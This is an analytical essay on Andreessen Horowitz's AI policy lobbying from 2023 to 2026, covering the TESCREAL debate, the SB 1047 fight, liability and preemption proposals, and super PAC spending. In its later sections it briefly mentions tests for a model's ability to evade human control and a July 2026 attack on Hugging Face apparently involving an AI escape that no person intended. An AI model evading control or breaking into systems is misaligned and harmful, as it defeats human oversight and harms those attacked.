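In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, after their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They explained that they were shifting their focus from harms already happening to the medium term, and planned a book for 2027. In February 2026 the newsletter published an essay by Justin Curl, Kapoor and others on why AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. One reason is that a lawyer who drafts faster also gives the other side more to answer. That month Narayanan and Kapoor also announced a paper with Stephan Rabanser on what they call the capability-reliability gap, which found that agents had become much more capable but only slightly more reliable. Businesses will probably be slow to hand important work to such agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but those that hurry will have more accidents.

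### One ideology or two

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that accelerationists and people who fear extinction share one set of ideas. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many followers of these movements hope that technology will let people, or whatever succeeds them, overcome the limits of biology and spread through space. Gebru and Torres trace that hope to twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that this hope drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, which believers expect to bring either paradise or ruin. They also say that companies harm marginalised people and use talk of safety to avoid answering for it. Gebru and Torres want engineers to build systems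 for defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything.

There is good evidence that the two sides share these ideas. Bostrom, Andreessen and Buterin all want life to spread to the stars, and Buterin also considers uploading human minds to computers. He calls d/acc a "subspecies of e/acc" and tells effective altruists that it is a rebranding of one of their own ideas. Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, presumably to annoy the people who had coined the term. A commentary on Buterin's essay in Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, also described the two factions as branches of one Silicon Valley ideology.

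The main objection is that people with the same dream can disagree about everything a lawmaker has to decide. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both hope humanity will settle the galaxy, but Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt to AI development and Andreessen says that slowing AI is a form of murder. Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, made a similar complaint in the magazine *Asterisk* about treating rival movements as one. Many people also fear AI without sharing the dream. Marcus, for example, worries about criminals using chatbots, and that worry doesn't depend on a theory of humanity's cosmic future. And even if the history is right, the origin of an idea is not evidence about whether engineers can control a powerful machine.

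Gebru and Torres could reply that both sides take the arrival of general intelligence for granted and argue only about how to manage it. That describes several of the companies fairly well, but not Yudkowsky, who thinks nobody should build it.

### What Andreessen has to add

Like Andreessen, Narayanan and Kapoor reject licensing and doubt that machines will take over, but they still want staff and rules to address present harms. Buterin shares most of Andreessen's optimism but wants a way to switch off the world's AI chips. Andreessen must therefore have further reasons for rejecting both sets of concerns, and they involve markets, regulators and speech.

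He has to assume that a company that harms people will usually lose by it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is often true. Waymo, the most careful of the self-driving companies they compare, did better than Cruise and Uber, though Cruise fell behind partly because regulators took away its licence. Their counterexample is social media. It is very hard to prove that a recommendation feed caused a particular harm, so competition has pushed companies towards more aggressive feeds. Hiring software is more like a feed than a car, because a rejected applicant sees nothing as obvious as a crash.

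Andreessen also has to assume that officials will do more harm than they prevent, either because big companies capture them or because they keep extending their powers. Buterin is just as suspicious of small groups with great power, but he tries to design rules that are hard to abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries such as steamboats, meatpacking and aviation, in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation stopped them. Officials sometimes fail badly, as Germany's did over nuclear power, but Andreessen's argument holds only if they fail nearly every time.

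Finally, Andreessen needs his comparison of bias with hate speech to extend his objection to censorship to AI ethics. Buterin also dislikes fights over censorship, but he never makes this comparison.

Andreessen's premises and his category-error claim are consistent with one another, and together they lead to rejecting both camps. But his position depends almost entirely on the premise that officials always make things worse. If that is true, new rules are a mistake even if AI might kill everybody and even if hiring tools do discriminate, so he didn't need to deny either. If officials sometimes succeed, he has to weigh each rule against the harm it addresses, as Buterin did with SB 1047.

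Andreessen doesn't hold to that premise himself, since his answer to criminal misuse relies on governments to enforce the law, ban harmful new uses and help with defence. A government that can do that can probably also check whether a hiring program selects fewer women than men.

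## What Andreessen's firm asked of lawmakers, 2023 to 2026

In the June essay, Andreessen told governments to enforce existing law and to ban harmful uses of AI as they appear. Since then, his firm, a16z, has written to legislators and published its own plans for AI law, and the firm and its two founders have given more than $100 million to political causes. These plans and payments show more clearly than the manifestos which harms the firm wants the law to address, because anyone who proposes a law has to say who must do what.

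### Little Tech

Two weeks after the October manifesto, President Biden ordered companies that train the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Within days Andreessen, Horowitz and other investors and researchers wrote to him in defence of open-source AI. They claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, which is that nobody can fully trace how a model arrives at an answer. That was untrue in 2023 and still is, though researchers can explain more now than they could then.

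In December 2023 Horowitz announced that the firm would start supporting candidates for office and would judge them on technology alone. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) named this policy in *The Little Tech Agenda*, where "Little Tech" means start-ups as opposed to the established giants. They write that bad government policy has become the greatest threat to start-ups, and promise to support politicians who favour Little Tech and oppose those who don't, whatever their party. This repeats the bootlegger argument from the June 2023 essay, with start-ups as the victims.

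Less than two weeks later they endorsed Donald Trump for president. Fortune (2024) reported their warning that Biden's regulators could crush start-ups and reduce America to a has-been like Argentina. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, finds their concern for small companies insincere because Andreessen sits on Meta's board. But investors in start-ups lose money when large companies shut out newcomers, so the concern is probably both sincere and in their financial interest.

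On the podcast where he and Andreessen explained their endorsement of Trump, Horowitz said, "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them," as Masnick transcribed it in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. He compared acting earlier to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that does 500 miles an hour and that nobody can control, and he thought Biden's approach to AI was a little like that. The principle is sensible, and the events of 2026 tested it.

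### The campaign against SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, aimed to prevent AI catastrophes. It covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train, and no model was publicly known to meet both thresholds at the time. Developers of such models would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor, be able to shut the model down, and take precautions against mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to Fortune (2024).

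The firm then set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes the site's claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". The firm said in an open letter that the bill would stifle open-source AI, and Wiener publicly accused the firm of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements".

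During this campaign, one of the firm's partners argued that fears of catastrophe distract from AI's real harms, an argument Andreessen had passed up in 2023. In a question-and-answer piece, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) calls worries about catastrophe "largely science fiction" and "a complete distraction". He says the real dangers are criminals who use AI for deepfakes, misinformation and spear phishing, which is fraud by messages tailored to one victim. Andreessen had dismissed one of these dangers a year earlier, when he put "misinformation" in quotation marks and treated concern about it as a pretext for thought control.

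Midha asked for investment in defensive AI, stronger enforcement and "zero liability at the model layer", so that only the people who misuse a model would face legal action. He did not propose a rule against deepfakes, which he cites only to argue that the bill is aimed at the wrong thing. Suppose a swindler clones a woman's voice and uses it to cheat her father out of his savings. Under Midha's policy, the police would look for the swindler, who may be abroad, while the company that supplied the cloning software would owe the father nothing, even if it knew what its customers were doing.

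On 2 August a16z (2024) sent Wiener a 14-page letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. Some of its objections were good. The bill required executives to certify their safety assessments under penalty of perjury, although such assessments are mostly guesses about unlikely events. It would have let a new state agency change the thresholds later with few limits. Its rules for people who modify somebody else's model were also unclear, which could have frightened small companies that build on open models.

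But the firm misused numbers to argue that the bill would cover start-ups. As evidence that start-ups "routinely" exceed $100 million in training costs, it noted that several had *raised* more than $100 million from investors. The bill's threshold applied to the cost of training a single model, and a company that raises $100 million also has to pay for salaries and many other things. In its letter, the firm also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number of models the law covered would at least triple within the year. The 3 × 10^25 threshold applied only to further training of a model the bill already covered. A new model had to exceed 10^26 operations, and on published estimates none of the three had come close.

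The letter compared the thresholds to export controls from the 1990s, which restricted the sale of "supercomputers" slower than today's phones. But those controls were based on speed, while SB 1047 counted total operations. At the firm's figure of 15.8 trillion operations a second, an iPhone 14 would take about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

In mid-August Wiener removed the perjury clause and the new agency, and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying a model. These changes addressed much of the letter, but Martin Casado, another a16z partner, dismissed them as "window dressing". The firm still opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Andreessen thanked him on X for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline".

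That December Casado (2024) urged lawmakers, in a column for Fortune, to base AI policy on evidence rather than "existential angst".

### Regulating use and not development

After the veto, the firm turned its objection into a general policy. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Matt Perault (2025), who leads the firm's AI policy, compares AI to a hammer, arguing that the law punishes people who hit someone with a hammer but doesn't regulate how hammers are made. He says that existing law already punishes people who use AI to commit fraud, violate civil rights or share intimate images without consent, and that prosecutors may need training and money more than new statutes. When he wrote this in January 2025, publishing a fake nude of an adult was not yet a federal crime.

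The comparison works for fraud, where a person decides to cheat and uses AI to do it. It works badly for medicines and aeroplanes, whose makers must follow detailed rules because careful use can't make a badly made product safe. Hiring software is more like a medicine. If a program favours men because of its training, the employer who uses it didn't choose that preference and may not know about it. The harm that appears in use was caused during development, which Perault wants legislators to leave alone.

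The firm put the same policy to the Trump administration. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, asked the White House to enforce existing law, fill gaps where necessary and let the federal government lead. They also asked it to clarify that copyright law protects developers who train models on other people's work, a practice many writers and artists consider a present harm. To support their request for a public institute that would lend start-ups computing power, they cited the federally funded centre at Illinois where Andreessen had worked on Mosaic as a student.

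In a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, the firm explains who should pay when something goes wrong. It no longer asks for zero liability. Courts would presume that a user is responsible for what a model produces at the user's request, and a victim could overcome the presumption in some cases, for example if the developer intentionally designed the product to do wrong. The firm also suggests:

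- caps on damages and a deadline for suing after a product's release;
- payment only for a defendant's own share of the fault, even if the other defendants can't pay theirs;
- legal protection for developers who report failures to the government;
- enforcement by public officials, instead of private lawsuits, for harms that arise from AI development;
- stricter, specialised rules for medicine, mental health and children.

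Some of these proposals are useful. A company that reports a dangerous fault should not fear that its report will be used against it in a lawsuit. The firm also makes a fair point that developers held liable for everything would protect themselves by refusing whole categories of harmless requests.

The guide offers very little to an applicant rejected by a biased program, though. Nobody designed the program to discriminate, so the firm's example of when a victim could overcome the presumption would not apply. The firm calls audits and impact assessments "weak proxies for harm", and it is right in the sense that an audit doesn't compensate anybody. But outsiders learn a program's selection rates through lawsuits or audits. The firm would limit private suits and drop audits, which would leave public agencies to look for bias, and the federal ones have largely stopped looking for the unintentional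 kind.

### The roadmap of December 2025

The firm's fullest proposal is a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which has nine parts, several of them on research, training, energy and better government services. The firm begins with punishing harmful uses and writes that AI is not a "get out of jail free" card. It says that civil rights law should apply when a company's AI tool discriminates in hiring or housing, and that enforcement agencies should get the budget, staff and expertise to bring such cases. This differs considerably from the June essay, where Andreessen mentioned algorithmic bias only as something related to hate speech. But the firm proposes no new duty here, and doesn't mention Trump's order of the previous April against disparate-impact enforcement.

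The firm would bar children under 13 from AI services unless their parents agree. Companies that know a user is 13 to 17 would have to give parents control over privacy, content and hours of use, and tell the user that the chatbot is not a human or a licensed therapist. Companies would also need a written procedure for users who talk about suicide. The firm also wants lawmakers to consider civil and criminal penalties where AI is used to solicit or traffic a child.

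In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a chatbot company whose 2023 investment round a16z had led. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with one of its characters. A year later the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle her case and several others. When a16z recommended parental controls for teenagers, Character.AI had already adopted a stricter policy.

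The firm opposes a California bill, vetoed by Newsom in October 2025, that would have made a similar policy compulsory. The bill would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage things like self-harm. In the roadmap, the firm calls the bill "misguided" and quotes Newsom's reason for the veto, that children can't prepare for a world full of AI if the law stops them from using it. This is a reasonable objection to a broad ban. The same day, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to have a procedure for suicidal users, so two of the duties that a16z recommended in December were already California law.

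The firm's transparency proposal is thin. Developers of powerful models would disclose who built the model, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the languages it supports and its terms of use. A buyer can usually find most of this on the company's website. The list doesn't include test results, so a hospital or an employer would not learn how often the model makes mistakes or which people those mistakes affect. The firm would exempt "less powerful models", so legislators would have to draw a line by computing power, cost or something similar, as Wiener did.

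The third part is the most surprising, because the firm suggests that a federal office should test models for their use in chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, and for "the ability to evade human control". Andreessen had called the fear of such a machine a category error, which would make the last test pointless. Testing is a better answer to that fear than his comparison of AI with a toaster, though the proposal covers only measurement and the firm says that any policy should follow the evidence.

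The firm therefore mentions present harms for several different purposes, as these examples show:

| What the mention of a present harm does | Dated example |
|---|---|
| It serves as a reason to reject a rule about catastrophe | June 2024: Midha names deepfakes, phishing and misinformation as the real threats and calls safety concerns a distraction, in order to defeat SB 1047 |
| It comes with the claim that existing law covers the harm | January 2025: Perault says this of fraud, civil rights violations and intimate images |
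| It comes with a specific rule that the firm supports | December 2025: a16z proposes parental consent under 13, parental controls, disclosures to minors and procedures for suicidal users |
| The firm opposes a specific rule aimed at the harm | December 2025: a16z calls California's vetoed bill on minors and chatbots "misguided" |

In the earliest of these examples, the firm cited a present harm to argue against a rule about catastrophe, and in the latest it supported a rule in detail. The change came after a year in which the firm's main goal, a single national standard, was defeated very publicly.

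### One rule for the whole country

In February 2025, Perault argued in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* that Congress should make the rules for designing and building AI models, while states enforced their own laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection. Lawyers call this kind of federal override of state law preemption. Perault also spoke well of a moratorium on new state AI rules, writing that it could establish a national approach while the technology was young and leave room for state laws later.

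In May the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium into Trump's budget bill. It went much further than Perault's division of labour, because it would have blocked state rules on automated decisions as well as on building models. Republican governors and attorneys general joined Democrats in opposing it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican, worried about children online and about musicians, whom her state had just protected against AI copies of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, the industry's most ambitious request, partly because of concern about present harms.

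Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn to pass it, this time as part of the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which critics such as the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of AI companies, see as a way around Congress. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome ones. It singled out a law that addresses a present harm, Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, claiming that it might force models to give false answers.

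The firm published its roadmap later that month. By then, The Daily Upside reported, nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a letter, written by a South Carolina Republican, against attempts to curtail state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was also planning consumer protections, according to the same report. In 2026 the White House sent Congress a seven-part request for legislation. The first part is about protecting children, according to *Understanding America’s AI Action Plan, Part II*, by the pseudonymous blogger Tree of Woe. Perhaps officials and investors had both noticed what decided the Senate vote.

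The firm's case for a national standard begins with the fact that software crosses state lines. Perault imagines a messaging app that has to behave differently in Florida and California, and notes that Texas didn't set America's policy in the space race. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts can strike down a state law that burdens such commerce far more than it benefits the state. The firm complains in *Who Regulates AI?* that states introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in a single year, many aimed at how companies build models.

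The firm also argues that new rules burden start-ups more than large companies with hundreds of lawyers, because a start-up may have none and must take engineers off its product to comply. In the January 2026 podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a16z's lawyers and Casado add that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon obsolete, and that uncertainty about them already discourages companies from releasing open models. They want legislators to focus on harmful uses until people better understand what risks AI adds to existing ones.

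Finally, the firm says it wants wrongdoers punished, and that this is in its own interest. Its funds last 10 to 20 years. Its investors would lose money if unsafe products caused a public backlash and the market collapsed, so the firm has a reason to care whether people trust AI.

These arguments deserve a serious hearing, but the number of bills exaggerates the patchwork of state laws, because most bills fail. States adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. The argument about costs also fits some rules much better than others. California's successor to SB 1047, passed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety reports, and its heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as finally enacted, has the same revenue threshold, which hardly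 any start-up comes near.

Rules on present harms do affect small companies. Since July 2023, New York City has required a yearly independent bias audit of any software employers use to screen job candidates, however small the company that wrote it. A start-up with five employees may struggle to pay for the audit, although counting how many men and women a program selects costs almost nothing. If the firm worries most about Little Tech, it has more reason to resist rules on hiring software than rules on catastrophe. It has fought both, but has put far more public effort into opposing rules on catastrophe, where the companies with the most to lose are giants such as OpenAI, in which it holds shares.

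### Money and access

In August 2025 the firm and its allies launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections so long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It backs candidates of either party who want a single national approach to AI. By February 2026 Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others had given it $50 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its advertisements covered subjects such as jobs and immigration and often didn't mention AI, a method the cryptocurrency industry had used successfully in 2024. A spokesman said the fund supported consumer protection "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers".

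The fund's first big target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Election filings show that an affiliate spent over $8 million against him, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First, a rival group that wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic, spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost the June primary. Protecting Little Tech doesn't explain the choice of target very well, since the Act's main duties fall on the biggest companies.

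NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that the victory also mobilised people who care about AI safety, and that Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress in the November election. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

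The 41 victories make the fund look more successful than it was, because it spent heavily on candidates who were already safe. It lost most of its competitive races, according to a WIRED report summarised in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its most embarrassing loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. The fund spent more than $4 million there on the Republican senator Darline Graham. The winners it backed may not be loyal either. It paid more than $2 million for advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules.

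Leading the Future is only one of the causes the firm funds. A New York Times analysis in May 2026 found that a16z and its founders had given more than $115.5 million in the election cycle, the most of any known donor at that point. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* lists some of the recipients, including Trump's own super PAC, which received $12 million, and the cryptocurrency fund Fairshake, which received $47.5 million, a large part of the total. George Soros had given $102.9 million by then and Elon Musk $85 million, according to Latin Times' *Who Is Andreessen Horowitz, the Silicon Valley Powerhouse Outspending Musk and Soros* (2026). Musk ended the campaign far ahead, with more than $445 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's final contribution at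 $116 million, most of it to Republicans, so they gave little more after May.

The firm also has access that most donors lack. According to a February 2026 Bloomberg report, relayed by the Polish technology site Spider's Web, a16z is the "first call" White House officials and Republican congressional advisers make before they act on AI. A former administration official told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist in practice has a veto over proposed rules, which the White House denies. One unnamed former official is weak evidence for a veto, but the firm's appointments make the "first call" claim plausible. In March 2026 Trump named Andreessen to his council of advisers on science and technology. Spider's Web reports that he also sits on a Pentagon advisory body and, since July, a Federal Reserve working group.

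This kind of influence is better at stopping laws than at passing them. By the November election, Congress had still not passed the national standard the firm wants. Jesse Hunt, the fund's spokesman, pointed out afterwards that no AI law can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. But deadlock in Washington doesn't entirely suit the firm, which has a real interest in a federal law because without one, states are free to write their own rules, subject to Trump's order.

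### The administration changes its mind

The administration that Andreessen and Horowitz had supported then began to restrict AI models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in spring 2026 the White House opposed, for security reasons, Anthropic's plan to expand access to its Mythos model from roughly 50 companies to about 120. In June the government made Anthropic turn off two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. An executive order had just set up a nominally voluntary testing programme, which Dean Ball called a licensing system in practice. He said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass.

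The June essay had warned against requiring a licence to release a model, and Andreessen had also opposed much milder measures. Under Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give a government institute early access to their models for tests that couldn't block a release. Andreessen said that Biden's approach to AI would impose "tyranny far beyond anything even imagined by the Communists and Fascists". Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* compares that remark with Trump's plans. At the end of June, Masnick could find no public sign that either investor regretted his choice. He concluded that they had used policy as an excuse and had wanted access to power all along.

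His main evidence for the motive is an interview with another investor, Jason Calacanis, who said business people would rather deal with a president who returns their calls, even at a price. Calacanis doesn't work for a16z and was describing Silicon Valley in general, so this is weak evidence about Andreessen. People with direct access to the White House may also prefer to complain in private. And the administration had given the firm much of what it wanted, including the end of Biden's order and the attack on state laws. Still, one might expect someone who saw tyranny in voluntary tests to object publicly when the government switches off a model. The nearest thing to a public comment was a satirical post on X, which Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, describes as mocking the arguments both for and against regulating AI. In July, 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They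 Got a Decel President Instead* made the same point as Masnick about effective accelerationists in general.

Horowitz had said that the time to regulate was when things started happening, and the attack on Hugging Face in the middle of that month was such an event. On 27 July, eleven days after Hugging Face made the attack public, a16z published a podcast episode in which Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, argued that AI needs no new rules yet. Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed the precautionary principle, competition with China and the possibility that existing laws already cover many of the risks. The firm chose to publish the episode after the attack became public, though the speakers may have recorded it before then, and the firm's summary doesn't mention the attack.

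Sinofsky would answer that hacking is already a crime, but existing law gives a prosecutor little basis for a case when no person intended the break-in. Under Horowitz's principle, this situation would need a rule, such as a duty to keep such tests off the open internet or to report an escape within a day. The firm's own roadmap also covers it, since it recommends that Congress fill gaps where existing law doesn't fit.

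On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to coordinate on slowing down and to admit outside evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Andreessen doesn't seem to have written a reply. In early October the latest post in the Substack newsletter where he had published both manifestos was the Little Tech Agenda of July 2024, though he mostly comments on X and on podcasts. Four days after Amodei's essay, Leading the Future announced another $2 million for Republican Senate candidates, and a strategist for the fund spoke of "embracing innovation" and of policies to protect workers and families.

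### What it has backed

The firm has supported in detail one group of rules on AI's present harms, the duties for chatbots that children use. These rules would help some families and go beyond enforcing existing law. They would also add little burden for the firm's start-ups, since pressure from lawsuits and legislation had already led one of them, Character.AI, to do more than the rules require.

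Its support elsewhere is general. It says hiring discrimination by AI should be illegal, which it already was, and asks for enforcement money, which would help if agencies wanted to use it. It opposes the audits that would uncover such discrimination and wants to limit private suits. In 2025 it mentioned fake intimate images only as something the law already covered. Its roadmap, released seven months after Congress made publishing such images a crime, doesn't mention them. It wants copyright law to favor developers.

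The firm hasn't visibly spent money on any of these causes. Leading the Future judges candidates by whether they want one national approach to AI, and it didn't make protecting children or fair hiring a condition of support. The roadmap also presents the child-safety duties as part of a package in which Congress takes over regulating AI development from the states. Nobody yet knows whether the firm would work to pass those duties in a separate bill that left every state law in place.
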